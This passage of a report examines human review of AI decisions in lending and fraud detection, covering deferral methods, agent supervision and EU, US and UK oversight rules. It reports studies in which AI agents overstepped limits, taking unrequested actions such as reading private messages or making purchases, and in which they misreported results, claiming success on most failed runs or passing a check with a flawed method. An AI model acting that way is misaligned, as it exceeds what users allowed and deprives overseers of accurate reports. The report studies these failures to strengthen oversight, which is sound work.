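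A fraud analyst who handles 200 alerts a day, 5% of them with planted errors, would see 214 planted errors in about a month. The 24 loan officers at the Chinese lender that Chen and colleagues studied approved an average of about 770 loans each in 2024, so at the same rate each would need more than five years to see that many. A bank could therefore probably score fraud analysts individually but loan officers only as whole teams, although the number of planted errors required depends on how much reviewers differ and how hard the errors are to catch. With one planted error per thousand cases, as in the example of doctors' emails, even a fraud analyst would need to review 214,000 cases.

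Holding loan officers accountable for real outcomes has a different weakness. If an officer is blamed only for defaults, refusing a loan is always safer for her, even when the risk is below the bank's limit. Planting refusals of low-risk applicants among the decisions she reviews would let the bank record when she wrongly accepts a refusal. If the bank counts these mistakes as well as defaults in her evaluation, she has less reason to refuse everyone who looks doubtful.

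Penalties make sense only for errors the reviewer could have caught by trying harder. Beck and colleagues' participants missed most of the figures that broke the reporting rules, and more effort might not have helped them. If most of a team misses a planted error of this kind, the bank should teach the rule before it cuts anyone's bonus.

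## Which cases should go to a person?

A bank can also spend its reviewers' attention better by choosing which cases they see. A case should go to a person when the expected gain from her decision is greater than the cost of her time. It isn't enough that the AI is unsure, because she may be no better at that kind of case. Let $a(x)$ be the chance that the AI is right on case $x$, $h(x)$ the chance that the reviewer is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong decision and $k$ the cost of a review. Then a review pays when

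$$[h(x) - a(x)]\,L > k.$$

Suppose a bank has 10,000 cases and enough staff to review 300 of them (the figures are invented).

| Type of case | Number | AI right | Person right | Change in right decisions if a person decides them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 9,000 | 99.5% | 97% | −225 |
| Middling | 800 | 75% | 80% | +40 |
| Unusual | 200 | 60% | 78% | +36 |

If people decided every case, the bank would make 149 fewer right decisions than if the AI decided alone. If people reviewed 300 cases chosen at random, it would make about 4 fewer. The best use of 300 single reviews is to cover all 200 unusual cases and 100 middling ones, which would add 41 right decisions.

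One more review would add 0.05 right decisions, because the next case in line is a middling one. If a wrong decision costs €400, that review is worth €20. If a review costs less than €20, the bank should hire more reviewers until they cover the other 700 middling cases.

Sending people the cases where the AI is least confident would select the same cases here, but only because those are where people have their biggest advantage over the AI. If people were right on 62% of the unusual cases instead of 78%, that rule would add 9 correct decisions, while using all 300 reviews on middling cases would add 15.

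The table assumes that either the AI or the person decides each case alone. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this arrangement from oversight, where the person sees the AI's output and can reject it. A bank that shows its officers the AI's recommendation should measure their accuracy when they can see it, since over-reliance could eliminate the advantage they have when they work alone.

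### Learning who should decide

Deferral is a rule that sends some cases to a person and leaves the rest to the AI. A bank can learn such a rule from past decisions. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, designed a method for fraud teams with three parts:

- A classifier estimates how likely each case is to be fraudulent.
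- A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each case. It can learn from one analyst's decision per past case, so the bank doesn't have to pay the whole team to judge the same cases.
- A program then assigns a whole batch at once, aiming for the most right decisions without exceeding anyone's workload.

Assigning cases as a batch matters when good analysts are scarce. Suppose Ana would be right on 90% of cases like case 1 and 85% of cases like case 2, while Ben would be right on 88% and 60%. Each has time for one case. If Ana gets case 1 because she is better at it, Ben gets case 2, and the expected number of right decisions is 1.50. Swapping the cases raises it to 1.73.

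The method gives costlier mistakes more weight when it trains the models. In the main test, missing a fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest customer. The cases were artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, that another model had already flagged. Nine simulated analysts and the classifier shared these alerts about equally. The table gives the cost of mistakes per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1.

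| Who decided the alerts | Fewer alerts | More alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody: reject every application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Analysts and classifier, earlier deferral method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Analysts and classifier, new method | 3.40 | 3.19 |

Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4% across six combinations of alert rates and costs. The method did no better than random assignment in one of the six, which had fewer alerts and the lowest cost for rejecting honest customers.

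The experiment's weak point is its simulated analysts. Alves and colleagues generated the analysts' errors from the details of each application, which gave the second model a pattern to find. They also assumed that people help, by making every analyst better, on average, than rejecting every application. The experiment shows that a bank could gain from matching cases to analysts if the analysts are useful and differ in predictable ways, but real analysts may be less predictable.

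*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, a 2026 paper on deferral theory, lists missing records and changes in experts' behaviour among the problems its analysis leaves out. Lenders face both problems, and they can't observe whether the loans they refused would have been repaid.

Deferring a case to a person causes more delay as the queue grows, and the rule in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) takes this into account. Suppose an analyst clears 30 payment alerts an hour on average. In a standard queueing model, an alert takes about 6 minutes from arrival to decision if 20 arrive each hour, 30 minutes if 28 arrive, and an hour if 29 arrive. A payment worth holding for 6 minutes may not be worth holding for an hour. People also get tired, but deferral systems usually keep the same threshold all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*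 (2026) proposes a rule that accounts for how much work each person has already done.

### Errors the AI is sure about

In the example, the AI makes 45 mistakes on clear cases, and under the best rule no person reviews any of them. If the model also wrongly treats 100 shops on closed streets as clear cases and is right about only 60 of them, another 40 mistakes go unreviewed. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* points out that a deferral system gets human feedback only on the cases it defers, so it may never detect these mistakes.

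The simplest remedy is to review a random sample of the cases the AI is sure about. Suppose the bank uses 30 of its 300 reviews for this. It then makes about two fewer correct decisions in every 10,000 cases, partly because people are less accurate than the AI on clear cases. After ten such batches, it has sampled 300 clear cases. If the AI's error rate on these cases is still 0.5%, the sample should contain one or two errors. If the rate has risen to 2%, it should contain about six. If the bank investigates whenever it finds five or more errors, it would catch the rise about 71% of the time, with a 2% chance of a false alarm.

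But the reviewers make mistakes too. At 97% accuracy, they would wrongly disagree with the AI on about nine of the 300 sampled cases, so only one disagreement in seven would be an AI error. The bank therefore needs to find out who was right before it counts an error. It can wait for complaints about payments, but to check refused loans it would have to lend to a few of the sampled applicants and see whether they repay.

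Independent double review can settle many of these disagreements sooner. If two people with 97% accuracy both reject the AI's answer, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the AI is wrong rises from 14% after one rejection to 84% after two. Accuracy on hard, unusual cases also rises, from 78% to about 88%, if two reviewers judge each case separately and a third breaks ties. Using the last 100 reviews this way would add about 7 correct decisions, compared with 5 from reviewing middling cases once.

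Both results depend on the reviewers making different mistakes. A second reviewer who sees the first one's answer won't be independent. The Greek teachers, for example, graded closer to a colleague's wrong grade when they had seen it. Two officers who read the same accounts can also both be unaware of the roadworks.

A second model could check every confident decision, which people can't. Suppose it is right on 98% of the clear cases and its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. The two would disagree on about 223 cases, including 44 of the 45 errors. If people were still 97% accurate on those cases, their review would add a net 37 correct decisions. But if the second model repeated 90% of the first one's errors, the two would disagree on 184 cases, only four or five of them errors, and review would cause a net loss of one correct decision. Two credit models trained on the same past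 loans could easily share that many errors.

The nearest evidence comes from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The paper estimates that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the problem in 74% of the runs. However, a language model made these assessments, and nobody reran the tasks with a judge in place. The sample also includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often a judge would object to good work.

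Random sampling has the weakest immediate effect on accuracy, but it is the only one of these remedies that doesn't require knowing where the AI makes mistakes or having a second model that makes different ones. The argument for it is still statistical. Alves and colleagues suggest giving each analyst some random cases, both to retrain the system and to compare analysts fairly when some get harder work, but they didn't test this.

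### A queue with more errors in it

Good routing may also help reviewers pay attention. In the example, the AI is wrong on about 3% of all cases but on 35% of the 300 most worth reviewing. People in the picture-search experiments missed fewer targets when targets were common, so errors should be easier to notice in a queue like this. Reviewers also have more reason to look. Adding 30 randomly chosen clear cases to the queue would lower its error rate only to about 33%.

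But a reviewer who expects one file in three to be wrong may object too readily to the clear ones. The bank could treat an objection to a sampled clear case as a request for a second opinion instead of an override. Simulated analysts don't get bored or suspicious, so the fraud experiment can't measure either effect.

### When reviewers choose their own cases

Overconfidence leads a reviewer to choose the wrong cases when she overrates herself more on some cases than on others. Suppose she can review only 300 cases. She thinks she is right on 95% of middling cases because they look familiar, but correctly estimates 78% for unusual ones. She will review only middling cases and gain 15 right decisions instead of 41. If she thinks she never errs on clear cases and reviews those instead, she will lose about 7 right decisions. But if she overrates her accuracy by 10 points on both middling and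 unusual cases, she will still review the unusual ones first, which is the best use of her 300 reviews.

Confidence in the AI also affects the choice. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners tended to check an AI agent less as they grew more confident in it. Dissanayake and colleagues found in a preliminary study of 12 people that users could describe having checked less but might not recognise it while it was happening.

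Yan (2026) let some people choose which of an AI assistant's actions they would review, in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

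| What decided which actions reached the person | Requests for approval | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing: the person saw all 18 | 18 | 40% |
| A model | 10 | 46% |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 on average | 60% |

People who set their own rules were the least protected, even though they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, so permission given in advance was not the main cause. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the people in its group, who still approved nearly half of them. Sending the right case to a person therefore doesn't guarantee the right decision.

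Yan didn't measure overconfidence, and the experiment doesn't explain why people with their own rules approved so much. Assignment to groups wasn't fully random, because the last recruits all went into the group with its own rules. Some approvals may also have been sensible. For example, 88% of the people who saw everything allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

### When the person hands the case back

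A reviewer can receive a case and still leave the decision to the AI. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, accept the AI's output unread, or accept it after checking. If she gives the task to the AI and makes an effort $s$ to check it, the chance of success is

$$p = p_a + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w,$$

where $p_a$ is the AI's chance of being right, $p_w$ is her own, and $\phi(s)$ is the chance that she notices an AI error.

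In the paper's main illustration, the supervisor is right 75% of the time, and success is worth 14 units more to her than failure. Suppose the task takes her 2 units of effort, and she is too bad at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile. If the AI is right 60% of the time, accepting its output unread would lose her an average of 15% of 14 units, or 2.1. That is more than the effort she would save, so she does the work herself. If the AI improves to 65%, the loss falls to 1.4, so she accepts everything and the success rate drops from 75% to 65%.

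The change is sudden because her gain is proportional to the amount of work she hands over, so she always does best by handing over either all of it or none. Huang and colleagues show that such jumps don't depend on these particular numbers, although the change is more gradual if each additional piece of work handed over has a greater downside than the last.

The worker in this example has an accurate view of the AI. Overconfidence makes things worse. If she believes the AI is right 65% of the time when it is still right only 60% of the time, she hands over the work and the success rate falls to 60%. Getting slightly better at checking can also backfire, because she may hand over work before she can check it well enough.

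Huang and colleagues find that workers check more when they are rewarded for checks their employer can observe, and that these rewards narrow the range of workers whose results get worse. For example, a bank might reward a recorded phone call to the borrower. These findings come from a mathematical model. The paper also fits the model to one clinician, who got 17 of 38 cases fully right alone and 15 with AI, a difference that could easily be chance. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time.

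### Supervising AI agents step by step

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as databases and web browsers. To prepare the bakery's loan file, an agent might fetch the accounts, extract the monthly sales, compare them with those of similar shops and write a memo. If it takes 20 steps, gets each one right 98% of the time and never corrects a mistake, about a third of its files will contain an error.

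The officer may miss failures by checking only the finished memo, because the agent's own account of its success is unreliable. In tests reported in *CURA* (2026), agents operating a computer claimed success in 90% of their failed runs and declared failure in none.

Approving every step has the opposite problem, because the officer would face 6,000 requests for 300 files, 98% of them for steps that were fine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both call approval fatigue a core weakness of this design, because people get used to the requests and stop reading them. Yan's participants let through 40% of the unrequested actions when they had only 18 to approve.

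Checking at a few intermediate points is a compromise. If the officer checks after every five steps, about 10% of her checks will involve a new error instead of 2%, and she will find it before the agent has built much on top of it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate where to put such checks by weighing the time each one takes against the time needed to trace a later error and redo the work after it. They had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. People finished 13.5% faster with intermediate checks than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred intermediate checks. The experiment didn't compare intermediate checks with approving every step, and faster completion doesn't show that a loan officer would miss fewer errors.

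Early checks look especially valuable. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through. In a loan file, that might be when the agent extracts the sales figures, before it calculates anything from them. The officer should also check before any step that is hard to undo, such as paying out the loan or closing an account. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating attention on such steps, and on those where uncertainty is high or other people could be affected.

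The information the officer sees at each check also matters. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each. In one, a participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, these effects could be much larger or smaller than they appeared.

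It is still sensible to ask an agent that writes loan memos to list its assumptions. If the list included "Treated March to May as normal trading", the officer who knows about the roadworks would have something specific to correct.

### Right answers from wrong methods

Checking results can also miss a faulty method. Passi and Singh observed this in a computational biology laboratory for *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society. Scientists there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check.

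A lending agent could make the same kind of mistake by estimating a bakery's annual sales from one typical month. The estimate might be nearly right for this bakery but badly wrong for one that sells most of its cakes at Christmas. An officer who checked only the total against the tax return would approve the flawed method along with the number.

Reading everything the agent did is impractical. In one study described by Passi and Singh, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totalled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few signs that would reveal a serious failure while there is still time to act. One scientist in the laboratory plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they didn't, something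 had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A loan officer could similarly check whether the monthly sales in the memo add up to the deposits in the bank statements.

Even a good test can miss errors. In the same laboratory, an agent moving data between two programming languages could shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look plausible.

People can prevent some failures by giving the agent more instructions before it starts. The scientists disagreed about how detailed these should be. Short instructions left the agent to choose its own method, while very detailed ones required the scientists to do much of the thinking themselves. A bank faces the same choice, but it can write its method down once and use it for thousands of files. For example, it could tell the agent to use 12 months of sales and to flag any month far below the same month last year.

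Passi and Singh studied scientists, so their report shows how an agent's errors can stay hidden but not how often this happens in finance. Their advice on authority also applies to a bank. Someone must have the time to inspect the agent's work and the power to stop it, restart it or reject its output. Otherwise the officer who signs the file takes the blame for steps she had no real chance to check.

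## What do law and financial regulators require of human review?

Most rules on human review require a person who can overrule the AI, but few require anyone to check whether that person's reviews improve decisions. The clearest exception is a rule on how much capital banks must hold.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender can still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorises them or when the person explicitly consents. If the lender relies on contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

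Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, lenders have a reason to have an employee review the score before they refuse a loan. In 2018, Europe's data protection authorities issued guidelines to stop organisations from doing this just for show. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the score without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

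The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in general terms, but wouldn't disclose how it weighted the factors. It argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, because the agency could refuse to give one on the grounds that it made no decision, and the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

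The court set no percentage for "draws strongly". It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. A bank that wants its decisions to fall outside Article 22 therefore needs an officer who looks at more than the score and can depart from it in practice.

This test measures influence rather than accuracy. If 200 applicants have low scores, an officer who approves 40 of them at random clearly isn't drawing strongly on the score, but her review doesn't help the bank or the applicants. Another officer might read all 200 files carefully and find good reasons to depart from the score in three, yet her record would suggest that she accepts the scores without review. The professionals in the European Commission's lending and hiring experiment would have passed easily because they mostly ignored the AI, but they earned no more than people without it.

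Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, borrowers can ask for human intervention whenever automated processing of their personal data forms part of the credit assessment, even if the decision is not solely automated. They can get an explanation, give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. These rules apply from 20 November 2026.

The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most solely automated decisions if people can learn about them, contest them and obtain human intervention. It defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision.

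### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that supplies a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

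The mixed results of Vicente and Matute's warnings suggest that making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A supplier can add an on-screen warning but doesn't control how many files a bank requires its officer to clear in a day.

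Article 14 also covers only overconfidence in the AI, and doesn't mention reviewers who trust their own judgment too much. An officer who wrongly overrides the AI's approval harms the applicant, just as one who accepts its mistaken refusal does.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short to learn whether most loans will default, and the logs may not include what the officer decided. Banks must keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. They must also monitor how the system operates, and they meet that duty by following the governance rules in financial law.

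The Act prescribes a particular method of review only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and not for credit. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work.

### Which systems count as high-risk

A system that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk even if it only supports a human decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists scores for consumer credit and mortgages as examples. It also lists scores that a credit agency passes to a lender, so an agency in SCHUFA's position can't avoid the rules by pointing out that the lender decides.

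The Act's credit-scoring category excludes systems used to detect financial fraud, as the text in Statewatch's *Annex I* shows. The fraud model that held the €2,300 payment would therefore not be high-risk under this category. A model that flags possible fraud in sickness benefit applications would be high-risk, even though a case handler investigates each flag, because a flag can delay or suspend someone's benefits. An honest customer may also suffer when their bank blocks a rent payment, but the Act does not require comparable training or authority for the analyst who reviews that alert.

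The bakery may fall outside these rules as well. The credit-scoring category and Article 22 of the GDPR both cover natural persons, so if the bakery is a company, neither gives it a right to human review. If the baker borrows in their own name, the GDPR applies, but it is less clear whether the AI Act does, because the Commission's examples are consumer loans and mortgages.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

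These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, public benefits and the other uses in the same list. It left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

Article 14 applies to systems already in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting Article 14. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

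The amendment also weakened a duty that already applies. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who use AI knew enough about it, but now they must take measures to help them learn. A bank could comply by offering a course, even if its officers can't recognise the model's errors afterwards.

The supplier of a credit-scoring system generally assesses its own compliance, and the Act doesn't explicitly require it to test the system with real reviewers. The word "effectively" in Article 14 could still mean that the supplier needs evidence that human oversight works. The amended law calls for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could specify what evidence is enough.

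### What bank supervisors expect

In April 2026, the main US bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends "effective challenge", in which independent experts examine a model and have enough influence to get it changed. It also recommends comparing the model's outputs with what later happened. Both practices test the model, so a bank could follow them closely without learning whether its loan officers' overrides helped.

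The previous guidance, from 2011, told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how they performed. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, were often a sign that the model needed revision. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, rescinds that guidance, along with a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The new guidance doesn't mention reviewers' overrides.

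The guidance is also less demanding in other ways. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank just for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, such as a language model that writes credit memos, but the regulators plan to ask banks for information about their use of these systems.

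EU law has a much stricter rule for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Article 172 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to record when staff override a borrower's risk rating and who was responsible. They must also analyse how those loans performed, including for each person responsible.

This comes closest to requiring evidence that review works, but it covers only loans the bank made, so it can't reveal mistaken refusals. One person's results can also be mostly luck. If an officer overrides the ratings on 100 loans that each have a 5% chance of default, two to nine defaults would be within the normal range of chance.

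In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, and they require independent validation and a senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk. The Authority is part of the Bank of England, where officials have since questioned whether reviewing individual decisions is an effective safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May 2026 that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

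That view fits the evidence on rare errors, since a reviewer who seldom finds a mistake is a poor final safeguard. But a senior manager may be as overconfident in the reviewers as the reviewers are in the AI, so making the manager accountable works only if someone measures what the reviewers miss.

### Reasons for rejected borrowers

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must give rejected borrowers, including businesses, the specific main reasons for a refusal, though a borrower may have to ask for them. The EU rules on automated decisions don't give companies this right. A US lender can't just say that the borrower did not reach its minimum score. A bakery could therefore learn that it was refused because of three months of low sales, and reply that roadworks had closed the street.

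The reasons a lender gives for refusing an applicant must reflect how it made the decision. If the model refuses the applicant, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If the model approves the applicant but an officer then refuses, they must come from the officer's assessment. If the score is borderline and an officer refuses after a review, they must come from both. Lenders therefore need to know what the officer added, which would also help them judge the officer's overrides.

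UK lenders have a narrower duty. If they refuse consumer credit because of information from a credit reference agency, they must tell the applicant so and identify the agency.

| Rule | What it requires | Evidence that review improves decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A reviewer with real influence, or a right to ask for one | None |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Explanation and review on request | None |
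| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A system people can oversee, and competent reviewers with authority | No explicit test with reviewers |
| EU bank capital rules | Records of overridden ratings | Performance of overridden loans, by person |
| US model risk guidance | Independent challenge of the model (recommended) | Tests of the model only |
| UK model risk principles | Independent validation and a responsible senior manager | Mainly tests of the model |
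| US credit law | Specific and accurate reasons for refusal | None |

### Do these rules protect anyone?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human review can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't do what the policies expect of them, because they defer to algorithms in some cases and override them badly in others. He also objected that requiring a reviewer makes a flawed system seem acceptable. The agency can adopt it with a false sense of security, and when it fails, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

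Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The first objection is too sweeping for lending, where officers with soft information sometimes improve on the model. The second is harder to test, because it requires knowing which systems agencies would have rejected if they couldn't promise human review. But one of the Commission's examples shows how the problem could arise. An AI system that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision is exempt from the high-risk rules, partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. If the handler reads only the summary, the system is still exempt, but the review that helped justify the exemption hasn't taken place.

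The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has reached a similar diagnosis. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists 12 mistaken assumptions:

- Two are about the technology: that it will operate only in the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person.
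- Seven are about people working with it: that automation doesn't influence their judgement, that a decision isn't automated if someone supervises it, that the supervisor has authority to decide, that people and machines do better together, that people have suitable means to override the system, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings.
- Three are about the reviewers themselves: that they know what to do, that they are able to do it, and that they have suitable intentions.

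Several of these match failures in the experiments and in Michigan's benefit-fraud scandal. The assumption about unusual cases fails whenever the model is wrong with high confidence.

The TechDispatch calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By that definition, a job description and an override button aren't enough to show that a bank's oversight is effective. But the document offers no legal interpretation, so it doesn't settle what "effectively" means in Article 14.

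### The case for review that adds no accuracy

Human review may be worth having even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give two reasons. People can be held responsible for a decision, whereas an AI system has no legal personality, so it can't compensate a victim or fear a penalty. People can also respond to someone's circumstances. In their example, a teacher learns that a failing student is caring for siblings and extends a deadline that an automatic rule would have enforced.

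Corrêa and colleagues think the AI Act only partly achieves these aims. Among other gaps, they say, the Act has no provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight or how long oversight should last.

Having someone to hold responsible is a poor reason to require human review when the reviewer has no real control. The TechDispatch cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the reputation of the system. Blaming a loan officer in that position won't compensate the borrower or improve the next decision. Holding the bank responsible is fairer and doesn't require an officer to review every case.

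The right to contest a decision is a stronger justification for human review, because the applicant can supply facts that neither the model nor the officer had. It may also direct reviews to the right cases. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people and would reverse 100 of those refusals if it looked at all the facts. If 30% of those 100 people ask for a review, and 10% of the others do, the bank receives 120 requests. Thirty of them, or 25%, deserve a reversal, compared with 10% of all refusals. But 70 people with good cases never ask, so the right to contest can't replace the bank's own checks on a random sample of refusals.

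### Requiring a test

An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, recommended that the law require randomised trials of human oversight. For each high-risk use, suppliers would have to test whether people can benefit from good advice and correct bad advice. If oversight couldn't prevent a system's biases, nobody could use the system in that form. The final Act doesn't include this requirement.

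The proposal addresses the main gap in these rules, but it would have the supplier run the test. Although a supplier can test whether people understand its screen, it can't reproduce a particular bank's officers, workload and bonuses, which all affect how many errors get through. The bank should therefore run its own trial, comparing the AI alone with the AI and its reviewers on the same cases.

Such a trial has to be fairly large. A bank needs roughly 96 AI errors to estimate the share that reviewers miss to within about ten percentage points. If the model is wrong on 1% of files, the trial needs about 9,600 files. Planting errors in a fifth of the files would cut the total to about 480, but people notice errors more easily when they are common, so the trial would probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors in normal work. A regulator that accepted the smaller trial would need to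 ask for some evidence from that work as well.
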